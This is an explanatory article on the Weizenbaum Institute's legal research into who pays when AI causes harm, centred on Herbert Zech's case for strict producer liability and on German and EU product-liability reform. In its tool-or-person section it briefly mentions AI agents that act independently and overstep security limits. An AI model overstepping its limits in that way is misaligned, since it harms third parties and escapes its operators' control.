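# The Weizenbaum Institute's legal research on AI liability, intellectual property and data

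## The institute, its lawyers and the problem AI poses for private law

The Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society is a research institute in Berlin that studies how digitalisation changes society. Its legal scholars ask, among other things, who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and who may own or use data and the things AI produces. Herbert Zech, a professor at Humboldt University and one of the institute's seven directors, is the scholar most closely associated with this work. Zech starts from the view that the machine remains a tool, but that AI moves control over a risk away from the people whom courts have usually held responsible, so liability has to follow the control.

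### The institute and its lawyers

In 2017 the federal research ministry held a competition for a "German Internet Institute". Seven partners won it: Humboldt University, the Free University, the Technical University and the University of the Arts in Berlin, the University of Potsdam, the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS and the social science centre WZB. The institute has been funded as a project ever since. According to the Senat von Berlin's *Entwurf einer Verwaltungsvereinbarung* (2026), a draft funding agreement, the federal government pays about €12 million a year and the state of Berlin about €1.3 million, and Brandenburg joins as a funder in 2026. The project phase ends in October 2027, after which the draft provides for permanent funding of up to €15 million a year, half of it federal, about 44% from Berlin and 6% from Brandenburg.

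Most of the Weizenbaum Institute's legal research takes place in one of its sixteen research groups. The institute's *Norm Setting and Decision Processes* describes the group's subject as the procedures for applying general rules of behaviour in digital space. These include court cases, content moderation on platforms and algorithmic decision systems. Liability for AI is only a small part of this subject. Zech is the group's principal investigator. Simon Schrör, a sociologist who works on intellectual property and the sociology of law, heads the group. Schrör and Zech also edit the open-access book series that the publisher Nomos launched in April 2025 (Weizenbaum Institute, *New publication series on Norm Setting and Decision Processes*, 2025).

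Several other lawyers in the group or associated with it work on AI, data or patents. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Jahresbericht 2025* lists a chapter by Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Lisa Markschies on the data duties in the EU's AI Act. The chapter uses two test cases, algorithmic bias and model collapse, which is the decay of models trained on other models' output. Melina Braun, a research associate, and Zech wrote about patents for new genomic techniques. Markschies, Zech and two co-authors commented on the German bill to implement the EU Data Act. Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies are associate researchers of the group, as are Andreas Engel, Peter Slowinski, Lucas Lasota and Thomas Wischmeyer.

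Zech studied biology after his bar exam, and in 2012 he completed his habilitation, the second thesis that German academics traditionally write, on information as an object of legal protection. He then taught in Basel and came to Berlin in April 2019, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Herbert Zech*. Some of his central terms predate the move, as he had already separated the risks of robotics, autonomy and connectivity in a 2016 book chapter while in Basel. The institute published the two texts this section mainly draws on, one in its Weizenbaum Series in 2020 and the other in its journal in 2023.

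### Who pays, and who has to prove what

Take a robot lawnmower that strays into the neighbour's garden and cuts the neighbour's foot.

Under fault-based liability, the mower's owner pays only if she failed to take the care the law requires, for instance by letting it run when she knew the boundary wire was broken. Under strict liability, she pays even if she did everything right, because she used a dangerous thing and that danger caused the harm. German law holds the keepers of cars liable in this way. Under product liability, the producer pays if the mower had a defect, such as a blade that keeps turning when someone lifts the machine. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, extends this liability to software, including AI systems, from 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026) explains this date to small software firms in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

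All of these require causation, so the mower, the owner's carelessness or the defect must have led to the injury. The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can find out what happened, and that is usually the injured person. If the mower kept no log, the neighbour can show that it cut him but not why it turned left. That is enough under strict liability, but a fault-based claim may fail because he cannot point to anything the owner did wrong.

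An exclusive right, by contrast, applies against everyone. If the manufacturer holds a patent on the way the mower navigates, it can stop anyone else from using that method, including a rival who worked it out independently. In its intellectual property work, the institute examines whether anyone should have a comparable right over the garden maps that the mower collects, or over text and images that an AI system generates.

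### Three technical changes

Zech's fullest account of what AI changes is *Risiken digitaler Systeme* ("Risks of digital systems"; Zech 2020), an extended version of the technical chapter in his expert opinion for the Juristentag, the German Jurists' Forum. It is mostly about technology and contains hardly any law, but it sorts the technology by questions that matter for liability: who could have known, who could have done something about it, and who can find out afterwards.

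The first issue is robotics. A purely virtual system can damage a reputation directly, but it can cause bodily injury only if a human acts on its output. A robot's output goes straight to motors and other actuators. Zech's early example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s in which a programming error physically harmed patients. Software that could injure people directly was exceptional then, but it becomes common as robots move from fenced-off factory cells into homes and streets. Whether the risk of injury rises depends on how risky the previous solution was, and better sensors can make a robot safer around people than its predecessors. Zech therefore does not claim that robots make life more dangerous overall.

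The second change is the ability to learn, which Zech treats as the useful core of the vague word "autonomy". Programmers cannot write rules for every situation when there are too many. Chess alone has around 10^120 possible games, more than there are atoms in the universe, and nobody can even estimate the number of situations a robot could meet in everyday life. Developers therefore let the system derive its rules from data or, as Zech puts it, train it instead of programming it. As a result, the programmer no longer fully knows the rules the system will follow.

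Zech mentions a classic failure in which developers accidentally trained an image recogniser on the captions, so it never learned to recognise the pictures. A mower could go wrong in the same way. If its training pictures showed only feet in shoes, it might stop reliably for every shoe in the test garden but not for a bare foot, even though its code contained no errors.

Zech treats unpredictability as relative to a person, because the programmer, the trainer, the user and the passer-by each know different things about the same machine. The statement that "AI is unpredictable" therefore does not settle anyone's liability. He sees no legal difficulty in a system that will only probably behave as intended, because safety law already works with probabilities and requires sufficient safety rather than certainty. A neural network in its basic form also gives the same output whenever it receives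 the same input. In 2020, Zech considered truly spontaneous or chaotic behaviour possible in complex networks, but only in the distant future.

Learning also makes it harder to explain an accident afterwards. Zech is fairly unconcerned that ordinary users don't understand these systems, since few drivers understand their engine and courts appoint experts. The problem arises when the experts cannot explain the system's behaviour either. To reconstruct what it learned, they would need a record of its training data, and the sheer volume of sensor data may make this impossible. Research on explainable AI helps somewhat, but its explanations hold only with a certain probability, so they are less reliable than those an expert could give after reading ordinary program code.

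Connectivity is the third change, and in Zech's view probably the hardest for liability law. Networked systems act on outside data, which may come from any number of people and may be wrong by accident or because an attacker tampered with them. Suppose the mower takes its position from a satellite correction service, its boundaries from an online map and its schedule from a weather provider. If it crosses the boundary, the map may have been out of date, the signal may have drifted, or the mower's software may have combined two errors that would have been tolerable separately. The neighbour has to choose whom to sue, and each possible defendant can plausibly blame another.

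According to Zech, however tangled the causes of a robot's behaviour, people can still identify the robot that did the damage, and the law can impose a duty on whoever is responsible for it. This works well for mowers and cars, but less well for software that runs on distributed servers and has no body to identify. Zech himself notes that the boundaries of such systems are getting harder to draw, yet a system must have boundaries to have a developer, an operator or a user.

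### Where the control went

A person pushing a mower by hand has almost complete control over it. The owner of a robot mower only chooses the hour and presses a button, and the manufacturer has already determined most of what matters for safety. Zech (2023), in *How Should We Regulate AI?*, generalizes this, arguing that automated systems have shifted control from users to providers. He therefore finds it reasonable that the draft AI Act placed most duties on providers and few on users. His work on liability consistently relies on the same principle: "Control is also the basis for attributing responsibility." Manufacturers can also keep control long after a sale, because software updates let them change how a machine behaves.

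A second shift takes place inside the production chain. Classical programmers had full control over what their system did. Programmers of a learning system decide whether it can learn at all, choose its architecture and can set outer limits, although mathematically provable limits are difficult to build. The rest of the control passes to the trainer, and its extent depends on the training method. In supervised learning, the trainer knows the rules in advance and picks labelled examples to match, such as pictures of cats and dogs. In reinforcement learning, the trainer only reports whether each answer was right. In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns that even the trainer does not know. With all three methods, whoever selects the source of the data also influences the result.

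For any given accident, Zech would therefore ask what the programmers fixed, who trained the system, and whether it was still learning when it reached the market. The answer to the last question can reverse the first shift, from user to provider. A manufacturer that "freezes" the system before sale keeps control of what it has learned, but if a mower goes on learning in the customer's garden, the customer becomes a trainer, perhaps without noticing. The shift to the provider is still a good rule of thumb, though it is less reliable when several firms train the same system one after another. Zech acknowledges such chains in the 2023 text, with pre-trained AI as a product in its own right, but doesn't say how responsibility should be divided along them.

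### Tool or person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots. Such a status could make the system itself liable when people have less control over it at every stage. Zech rejects the idea, for different reasons in 2020 and 2023.

In 2020, Zech accepted that the law could grant AI systems legal personality. Legal personality is divisible, and the law already recognises entities that count as persons only for some purposes, such as bearing liability. The law could also leave personality aside and treat AI systems like human assistants, whose conduct it attributes to someone else. But Zech asked whether treating AI systems as tools would produce sensible results more simply. Strict liability could then cover harm, and AI-made works and inventions could be protected using the idea behind related rights, which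 protect an investment or a performance without requiring a human creator's originality.

By 2023, with generative AI in general use, the tone is firmer: AI "is and remains a tool". Zech now lists differences between artificial and human intelligence. AI systems process enormous amounts of information quickly and connect directly to the internet, to machines and to each other. They also use a great deal of energy, have no moral compass, tend to make things up and can be switched off. The list is a fair warning against confusing fluent text with a mind, but as an argument about legal status it is weaker than the one in the 2020 paper, which addressed the relevant question of whether legal personhood would be useful. A limited company has no moral compass either, and its owners can dissolve it, yet it is a legal person because that is useful.

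In a 2018 article in the journal *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, Gunther Teubner, a private law scholar and legal theorist from Frankfurt, argued that software agents should have partial legal capacity, limited to the functions they perform. An agent could conclude contracts as the representative of the person who deploys it, and that person would be liable for its wrongful decisions much as an employer is for an employee's. Teubner did not propose full personhood, under which the agent would pay from its own assets. He argued that fault-based liability leaves a gap because no human has breached a duty when a trained system takes a decision that no human made or could foresee. He considered strict liability the wrong way to fill that gap, since lawmakers designed it for the dangers of things, whereas here the harm comes from a bad decision.

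The two positions are closer than their labels suggest, since a human or a company pays under both. They differ in what the victim must show. Teubner's employer-style rule requires that the agent fell short of some standard of proper conduct. If the mower behaved as well as any careful gardener and still cut the neighbour's foot, the owner owes nothing under this rule, but she pays under strict liability. So the theory that treats the machine more as an actor may give the injured neighbour less. It also needs a standard of care for machines, which somebody would have to develop.

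The tool premise still holds as a statement of current law, even for the AI agents of 2026, which carry out whole tasks on their own. In *Wer haftet für KI-Agenten?* (Hauser 2026), a September interview for the legal trade publisher JUVE, Benedikt Flöter and Charlotte Petrasch of the law firm YPOG explain why such agents are not legal subjects, even when they act independently and overstep security limits. Their explanation is advice to companies, not a reply to Teubner, but it shows that greater independence has not by itself changed how the law classifies AI agents.

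Parts of the premise no longer describe the technology well. Switching an agent off protects nobody if the harm occurs before anyone notices. Zech's paper quotes the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who in 2018 drew the line between tool and person-like entity at systems that navigate independently and take adaptive actions nobody could foresee in detail. Many agents now plausibly meet that description. This does not undermine the better version of Zech's position, which rested on strict liability being an easier way to compensate the victim, not on AI being simple or passive. But where a legislature does not enact strict liability, calling the agent a tool leaves open the gap that Teubner described, and the neighbour with the injured foot still has to look for a human who did something wrong.

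## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

Zech wants producers to pay for the harm that high-risk AI systems cause, even if they were careful. His reasons are mainly economic. In *Liability for AI* (2021), an *ERA Forum* article that names both his Humboldt chair and the institute, he treats liability chiefly as a way to influence what people do before an accident. His 2020 Bitburg lecture, published as *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* ("Liability for artificial intelligence"), takes the same approach and discusses insurance in more detail.

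### What fault-based liability leaves out

Zech thinks a risky technology is worth having if its benefits exceed its harm. He looks for the liability rule that brings people closest to the best balance between the two, not one that prevents every accident. People who will have to pay for an accident have a reason to think about it in advance, and what they think about depends on the rule.

Fault-based liability gives an operator a reason to take the required care, but no reason to do more or to consider whether the activity is worth the remaining risk. Courts decide how much care is required by weighing the usefulness of the conduct against its danger. They can only do this well if they understand the danger, and engineers usually understand the dangers of a new technology better than judges do. Judges also decide after the accident, when the risk looks more obvious than it did before, so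 a firm cannot be sure in advance what will count as careful.

Fault-based liability cannot cover development risks, which are dangers nobody could have known about, because nobody can have a duty to avoid them. Zech would make the people closest to the development liable for these losses, so that they have a reason to find out what could go wrong.

Fault-based liability has one advantage here, because people who bear their own losses try to avoid danger. But this works only if they know about the danger and can avoid it, which is rarely true of systems that are new and in use everywhere. In the lecture, Zech mentions that lawmakers could give people a way to avoid the danger, for instance by making sellers offer a version that does not learn, or a switch that turns learning off. Without such an option, fault-based liability promotes technology at the expense of the people it injures. Zech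 thinks this may have happened in early industrialisation. He considers it unacceptable today, partly because it is unjust and partly because the public may turn against the technology.

Product liability does not close the gap, even though lawyers often call it strict. The victim has to prove a defect. Zech agrees with Gerhard Wagner, a private law scholar also at Humboldt University, that this requirement is in effect a test of fault. The 1985 Product Liability Directive also gave producers a defence for development risks.

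### A robot that does more harm than good

The following figures are invented. A robot earns its operator €80,000 a year after the cost of due care, but still causes €100,000 of expected harm a year to other people. The operator could redesign it for €30,000 a year and cut the expected harm to €40,000.

| The operator's choice | Her result under fault-based liability | Her result under strict liability | Result for society |
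|---|---|---|---|
| Run the robot as it is | +€80,000 | −€20,000 | −€20,000 |
| Redesign it | +€50,000 | +€10,000 | +€10,000 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under fault-based liability, she runs the robot as it is, and society loses €20,000 a year. Under strict liability, her result equals society's in every row, so she chooses the redesign, or stops if no redesign is available. Economists call this internalising the risk. Strict liability works even if the state knows none of these figures, which is why Zech favours it for technologies that the state understands poorly.

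The argument about the redesign depends on courts knowing less than operators do. The redesign costs €30,000 and prevents €60,000 of harm, so a court that knew about it could treat it as part of due care, and fault-based liability would then lead to the redesign as well. The argument about the case without a redesign doesn't depend on this gap in knowledge, because even a perfectly informed court will normally let a careful operator keep running the robot at other people's expense.

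The table also covers only the operator and the victims. Suppose the robot gives the neighbourhood another €30,000 of benefits that the operator cannot charge for. The robot is then worth running as it is, but under strict liability she would still refuse to run it. Zech partly answers this by arguing that those who benefit from a technology should also bear its risks. Patents let innovators capture more of the benefits, so it is reasonable for them to bear more of the risks.

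*Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe* (Buiten and Pullen, 2022) raises a more serious difficulty. Lawmakers usually reserve strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, and AI is often safer than what it replaces. For example, the operator might be able to hire a human crew that earns her €70,000 but causes €150,000 of harm despite all due care. Strict liability for robots alone would lead her to hire the crew, although it is more dangerous, because even the redesigned robot would earn her only €10,000.

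Zech would limit strict liability to clearly defined high-risk systems, judged by their technology and sector of use. This narrows the problem but does not remove it, since a surgical robot can be high-risk and still safer than a surgeon. The objection is weak for cars, because German law holds the keeper strictly liable whether a person or a computer is driving.

### Innovation, unknown risks and empty companies

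Zech regards deterrence of innovation as the most important argument against strict liability. He replies that strict liability forbids nothing and leaves the decision to the people who know the technology best, whereas a regulator who cannot assess a risk may have to ban it. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to keep improving a product until it is safe enough to sell, and the public may accept the product more readily if victims can count on compensation. To avoid needless deterrence, he wants liability to have clear conditions and upper limits, so that firms can calculate and insure the risk.

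Upper limits can make a risk insurable, but they also weaken the incentive that justified strict liability, a drawback he does not discuss. If a limit reduced the operator's expected payments from €100,000 to €60,000, she would run the original robot at a profit of €20,000, and society would again lose €20,000.

An economic model by Langlais and Li (2025) casts some doubt on Zech's claim that strict liability promotes technology, at least in markets with a single dominant firm. In the model, a monopolist decides how much to invest in making a robot autonomous. The robot can run by itself or under a human driver, and it may injure third parties in either mode. Which combination of liability rules led to the most output and autonomy depended on the size of the market, but extensive use of strict liability never dominated. This does not refute the case for strict liability itself, since in the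 robot example strict liability also rightly reduces output.

Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott raise another, economic objection in their textbook. They argue that if even the developers cannot recognise a risk, making them pay for it cannot change their behaviour. Zech replies that ignorance is a matter of degree. A firm that releases a new kind of learning robot may not know how the robot will fail, but the firm knows that new kinds of failure are likely, and it can test for longer or start with fewer machines. This reply is convincing for a technology that everyone recognises as new, but less so for a danger in a product that everyone considered harmless. In that case, strict liability still compensates the victim but hardly influences anyone's behaviour.

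The incentive is also weaker for a firm with few assets. If a company with €25,000 in assets faces a possible claim of €1 million, its owners risk only the €25,000. Zech suggests two remedies from existing German law. Compulsory liability insurance, as for cars, suits large numbers of small risks. For larger risks, lawmakers could require firms to show in advance that they can cover a claim, as the statutes on environmental liability and genetic engineering do.

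### Producers first

Strict liability has these effects only if the person who pays can do something about the risk. According to Zech, that person must contribute to causing the risk, know about it and be able to change their behaviour. Automation leaves users little influence over the risk beyond choosing whether to use a system, and Zech expects even that choice to become harder as digital systems spread.

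Zech therefore wants strict liability for high-risk systems to fall primarily on producers. If someone else developed the technology, the producer can pass the cost on to them through contracts such as patent licences. He would also hold operators strictly liable, but only if running digital systems is their main business. A company with a fleet of automated taxis, for example, sees how its cars behave across thousands of trips and can take them off the road. He would not make consumers strictly liable, because they have no special knowledge of the risk and making them weigh it would therefore achieve nothing.

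An EU expert group distinguished frontend operators, who decide on the use of a system, from backend operators, who continuously supply its features, data or support. A manufacturer that keeps updating its cars may well be a backend operator. The European Parliament later adopted a definition under which a frontend operator must also benefit from the system. Zech questions whether someone in full control of a risk should escape liability because they gain nothing from the system, though he finds such a case almost unthinkable.

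An obvious alternative is to treat robots like cars and make every owner strictly liable and insured, whether or not they control the robot. In Zech's view, the German rule for cars mainly spreads losses and does little to prevent them. Zech also objects that there may be too many systems to insure, and that premiums would cover the machine that directly caused the harm while more distant contributors, such as data suppliers, paid nothing. The number of systems alone is not a convincing reason, since Germany already insures tens of millions of vehicles, but the objection about distant contributors is much stronger.

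Zech takes much of this economic analysis from Wagner. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018), which summarises Wagner's essay of the same name, describes the manufacturer as the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Every car in a fleet runs the same algorithm, so the manufacturer determines how all of them behave and may be the only one with practical control.

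This is a reason for caution about holding users liable, because making them pay cannot improve an algorithm they cannot change. Wagner's reading of product liability also limits what strict liability can add. If product liability already works like fault-based liability, producers already have a reason to be careful, so a new rule has to be justified by its effect on how much they use a technology and how hard they look for unknown risks. Wagner does not oppose strict liability, however, and Zech cites both the essay and a 2020 article by Wagner in the insurance law journal *Versicherungsrecht* in support of placing strict liability for high-risk systems primarily on producers.

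### People who supply data

Learning systems have created a market for training data, whose suppliers can cause harm without making or running a machine. In 2021, Zech observed that lawyers had discussed rights in data at length but had not yet thoroughly examined the liability of data suppliers. He thought the law might have to clarify this liability or even limit it. A year later he published an article on the subject, "Haftung für Trainingsdaten Künstlicher Intelligenz" ("Liability for AI training data"), in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*. Wilmer recommends the article in *KI-Haftungsfragen*, a set of slides from Darmstadt, and lists the supplier's responsibilities as the quality, origin and metadata (descriptions of what a dataset contains) of the data.

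Suppose a supplier sells 100,000 labelled street photographs, all taken in daylight. A manufacturer trains a delivery robot on them, and the robot hits a pedestrian at night. The supplier knew how the photographs were collected and could easily have described their limits. But it may not have known what the manufacturer was building, what other data the manufacturer would add, or whether anyone would test the robot in the dark.

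If liability follows control, the supplier should answer for the labels and the description, and the manufacturer for whether the data suit the robot. A supplier that sold the photographs as "day and night" would be responsible for the false description. If it had clearly marked them as daylight pictures, the mistake would be the manufacturer's. Strict liability would fit the supplier badly, because it has no influence over whether the photographs end up in a toy or in a truck. But Zech's principle that risks should go with benefits applies to data suppliers too, so the more the law lets them profit from their data, the harder it is to justify sparing them the cost of the harm.

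### A car misled by faulty data

Faulty data can also reach a system while it is running. For example, a connected car receives a false message that the junction ahead is clear, drives on and injures a cyclist. The message may have come from another vehicle or from a traffic platform, and nobody can find out which.

Strict liability still helps the cyclist, because the car is easy to identify and its producer has to pay. But it can make preventing harm more expensive than necessary. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the sender of the false data could prevent €50,000 of expected harm with a €5,000 check, while the carmaker could prevent the same harm with €40,000 of extra sensors. The carmaker buys the sensors, since they cost less than paying for the accidents, and the sender saves €5,000 and carries on as before. This prevents the harm, but at eight times the necessary cost. Zech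 fears that distant contributors will become careless if the law never holds them liable.

In a more complex case, nobody may be able to show which system caused the accident. The victim then bears the loss, and nobody has a reason to be more careful. Lawmakers can help by presuming causation, but they must still decide who is presumed to have caused the accident.

The carmaker still has some control, because it decides which data its cars use. If it has to pay for every accident, it has a reason to accept only messages with a verified sender, to keep logs and to make its data suppliers reimburse it for their mistakes. Strict liability could therefore make it possible to trace some of the data that can't be traced now. This should work well for data that the carmaker buys under a contract, but less well for warnings from passing cars, which are useful because any car can send them.

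### Insurance in place of liability

For accidents that nobody can trace to a particular person, Zech proposes a liability-replacing insurance modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. It would differ from compulsory liability insurance, which pays only if the insured person is liable. The cyclist would not have to prove who sent the message or that the carmaker did anything wrong, only that a system of a type covered by the scheme was an essential condition of her injury. Lawmakers would have to define these types of system in advance.

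Everyone would be insured, but only those who can typically influence the risk would pay contributions. For Zech, these are producers and professional operators. In return, they would no longer be liable to the victims. Their contributions would depend on the risk class of their systems, with a surcharge for certain kinds of misconduct. A public body would run the scheme, much as the *Berufsgenossenschaften*, the accident insurers for each branch of industry, run workplace accident insurance. It could also issue safety rules and collect and publish information on accidents.

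The main objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for the damage. To prevent this, Zech relies on the surcharges and on recourse, where the insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from a wrongdoer. Recourse brings back the problem of proof, since the insurer has to show who acted wrongly. But an insurer has experts and money, so it is better able than an injured cyclist to pursue a claim against a carmaker. It would also have records of many accidents. If forty cars misread the same junction in a month, the pattern may point to a faulty data source that no single victim could have found.

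Even so, the scheme as Zech describes it does not fully solve the problem that led to it. The sender of the false message pays a contribution only if it is a producer or professional operator, and the insurer can seek recourse only if it finds the sender. Requiring data suppliers to contribute would solve part of this problem and fit Zech's principle that contributions should follow control of the risk, but someone would have to decide which of the many sources of data count as suppliers.

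Zech presents insurance as the last of three stages. In the short term, courts can adapt duties of care and the burden of proof, with product liability playing a large part. In the medium term, lawmakers should consider strict liability for certain clearly defined systems. In the long term, AI accident insurance is an option for a world in which people can no longer avoid digital systems.

The short-term stage is hard to reconcile with the rest of the lecture. When judges raise duties of care until fault-based liability resembles strict liability, they take over a decision that belongs to the legislature, and firms cannot tell what the law requires of them. Zech calls the effect on incentives "verheerend", or devastating. By his own argument, courts can fill the gap for a while but should not do so for long. Yet he sets no date or threshold for moving to strict liability, which only the legislature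 can introduce.

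## How German and EU lawmakers answered the call for strict liability

Neither Germany nor the EU has introduced the strict liability for AI that Zech called for. Lawmakers instead made it easier for victims to prove their case. From 9 December 2026, people injured by a robot can sue its producer under much more favourable rules of evidence, but the producer is still liable only if the robot was defective. The German Jurists' Forum had recommended going further.

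### The resolutions of the Juristentag

Zech's expert opinion for the 73rd Juristentag appeared in 2020, and the congress debated it in Bonn in September 2022. The opinion was Zech's own work, though the Weizenbaum Institute published the longer version of its technical chapter. *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), by the Arbeitsgruppe "Digitaler Neustart", summarises the opinion in detail. This working group of the German federal states advises their justice ministers on private law and digitalisation.

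Zech writes that courts could use existing law to require producers to program, train and monitor their systems carefully. They could also find a learning robot defective, for example because it can keep learning without safety limits after it comes onto the market, or because it is poorly protected against network attacks. But the victim has to prove that the defect existed when the robot came onto the market, which is hardly possible if the robot has kept learning since then or has acted on data from the network. Zech also fears that when many people may have contributed to an accident, those responsible will not be identified.

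Courts could respond by reversing the burden of proof, as German law already does for collapsing buildings and for harm done by employees. Zech thinks this would help but would leave firms uncertain while the case law developed. He therefore proposed strict liability for digital systems that can learn or are networked, if they directly control hardware. Producers would be liable, and so would operators whose main business is running digital systems.

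Gerhard Wagner, whose economic analysis Zech draws on, chaired the congress's civil law division, according to Betriebs-Berater's *Beschlüsse des 73. Deutschen Juristentags* (2022). The division agreed with Zech about producers and recommended making them strictly liable even without a defect, through separate rules that take account of the autonomy and risk of particular kinds of system.

For operators, the division went further than Zech. It wanted both businesses and consumers to be strictly liable when they run a system that endangers other people and their property about as much as a car or an aircraft does. The model was § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, which makes the keeper of a car strictly liable. The operator of any digital system would also be liable for presumed fault unless it could show that it had taken due care.

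Zech had advised against making consumers strictly liable. The Juristentag published no reasons for its resolutions, but one plausible explanation is that the division cared more about compensation than prevention. The victim of a car accident can usually identify the keeper and claim from the keeper's insurer, which is useful even if the keeper could not have prevented the accident.

### The Parliament's draft and the Commission's proposals

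In October 2020, the European Parliament had proposed a draft regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and other operators liable only for fault. An annex was to list the high-risk systems. In April 2020, the German MEP Axel Voss had suggested listing drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning machines for public places. The Parliament deleted the list and adopted the draft with an empty annex.

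Zech criticised the draft because its definition of operator might leave producers out. Including backend operators, who are often producers, reduced this problem. But under the draft, a backend operator who was also the producer would be liable under the Product Liability Directive, which requires a defect, unless it was also the frontend operator or the only operator. If a manufacturer had sold a hotel a robot on the high-risk list and updated it every month, the hotel would have been strictly liable and the manufacturer liable only for defects, which is almost the reverse of what Zech wanted.

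On 28 September 2022, five days after the Juristentag ended, the European Commission presented two proposals instead of adopting the Parliament's approach.

The AI Liability Directive was meant to help victims with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Once fault was established, the court could also have presumed that it had caused what the AI system did or failed to do. Defendants could have rebutted both presumptions. If a company had failed to monitor its robot properly, for example, the victim would not have had to explain how better monitoring would have changed the robot's behaviour, but she would still have had to show that this behaviour injured her.

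For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption of causation applied only if the court considered proof "excessively difficult". The Bundesrat (2022), which represents the German state governments in federal legislation, found this too vague. It pointed out that the inner workings of a large share of AI systems are hard to explain, so the condition would hardly distinguish between cases. It also feared that victims of high-risk systems might sometimes be worse off than other victims, because their presumption depended on a breach of certain listed duties.

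The Commission's other proposal was to revise the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The revision covered software, and it extended the rules on disclosure and easier proof to all products, with or without AI.

In 2023, Zech called it unfortunate that the Commission had not adopted the Parliament's strict liability. But he regarded the product liability proposal as a "suitable (albeit not strict)" rule for AI, even though he considers the defect requirement a test of fault. (His footnotes swap the titles of the two proposals.) His reason is that product liability puts the burden on producers, to whom control has shifted. On this point the Commission's proposal suited him better than the Parliament's draft, although the Parliament had used the words "strict liability".

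### Is it only a problem of proof?

In Germany, the environment committee of the Bundesrat asked for strict liability for AI systems operated in the EU. It argued that this would make it more likely that only safe systems with previously assessed risks came into use. It also thought that making fault easier to prove would still leave gaps, because victims often had no realistic way of proving it. The committees for legal affairs and EU affairs recommended the opposite and praised the Commission for not creating a new form of no-fault liability (*Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, Bundesrat, 2022). On 16 December 2022 the full Bundesrat adopted their wording and left out the environment committee's request.

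The Arbeitsgruppe "Digitaler Neustart" explained this position more fully in March 2023. In its view, strict liability requires a special danger, meaning that harm is especially likely or could be especially severe. The group concluded that opacity, learning and connectivity mainly make it harder to find out who caused the harm, and that a rule of evidence is the right answer to this problem of proof. It added that careful programming, training and monitoring can contain the risks of autonomy, and that an autonomous system may make fewer mistakes than a person doing the same job.

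Buiten and Pullen raise a similar objection, that AI is often safer than what it replaces. Their objection is mainly about comparing risks and would apply even if every accident were easy to explain, whereas the working group's argument depends on the claim that better rules of evidence can solve the problem.

This claim is convincing for accidents whose causes cannot be traced. If a victim cannot find out which of four firms sent the faulty data, her difficulty is the same whether the danger was large or small. A presumption can help her, and firms that can show they were careful still do not have to pay. Zech himself considered reversing the burden of proof for this reason.

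However, much of Zech's case for strict liability has nothing to do with proof. If a robot records everything it does, experts might be able to explain exactly how an accident happened and still agree that nobody could have predicted it. Rules of evidence can't help the victim then, because everything relevant is known and nobody was at fault. The victim bears the loss, and liability law gives the producer no reason to look for the next unknown danger.

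The distinction between danger and difficulty of proof is also less clear than the working group suggests. Firms have less reason to prevent accidents that they expect nobody will trace to them, so poor traceability can make accidents more likely. Good rules of evidence would reduce this effect, but only if they apply to the right firm.

The group had further objections to strict liability for producers. The user decides where and how much to use a robot and keeps profiting from it, whereas the producer profits when it is sold. Producers would be unable to calculate the risk and might be unable to insure it. No German statute makes a producer liable in this way, even for dangerous products such as aircraft or medicines.

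The point about calculation is doubtful, since a producer with thousands of robots in use can estimate accident rates much better than a customer with one. The point about use is stronger, because the producer may not know whether a robot will work in an empty warehouse or a crowded street. But it is weaker when the producer supplies continuous updates or charges by the hour. The group accepted that such a producer keeps some influence and continues to profit. It was willing to extend product liability for as long as that influence lasts, but not to give up the defect requirement.

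The group was more open to strict liability for operators, who decide on the use of a system, but saw no system that needed a new rule. Keepers of cars and drones are already strictly liable. In January 2023, the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag's *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/Haftung beim autonomen Fahren* (2023) confirmed that the rule for cars covers vehicles driven by AI. For medical robots, the group relied on the doctor's duty to inform patients about the risks. This argument is weak because a patient's consent to an operation does not settle who should pay if the robot fails, and a visitor knocked over by a robot in the corridor has not consented at all.

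The working group's position is compatible with the Juristentag's resolutions on operators, but the two disagree in principle on producers. The Juristentag wanted producers to be liable even without a defect, which the group rejected even for especially dangerous systems. The group saw no contradiction because both judged each system's danger separately.

The state justice ministers endorsed the *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“* (2023) in a Justizministerkonferenz resolution in May 2023. They considered the AI Liability Directive a coherent solution, but thought the revised Product Liability Directive went very far because it made proof easier for all products, not only for AI. The EU later enacted the revised Product Liability Directive and dropped the AI Liability Directive.

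### The law from 9 December 2026

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it has since withdrawn it. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, dates from October 2024. The German government introduced its bill in February 2026. In its presentation *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the medical technology association BVMed expected parliament to finish by the end of May. But the Bundestag did not vote until 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new act replaces the Product Liability Act of 1989.

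The old act continues to govern products that came onto the market up to 8 December 2026, so two robots of the same model may fall under different laws. The directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December, but the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this to after 8 December.

Under the new rules, software is a product however the provider supplies it. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) notes an exception for open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Victims can also claim for damage to data they use privately. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, they may be able to sue an importer, a fulfilment service provider or, under certain conditions, an online platform.

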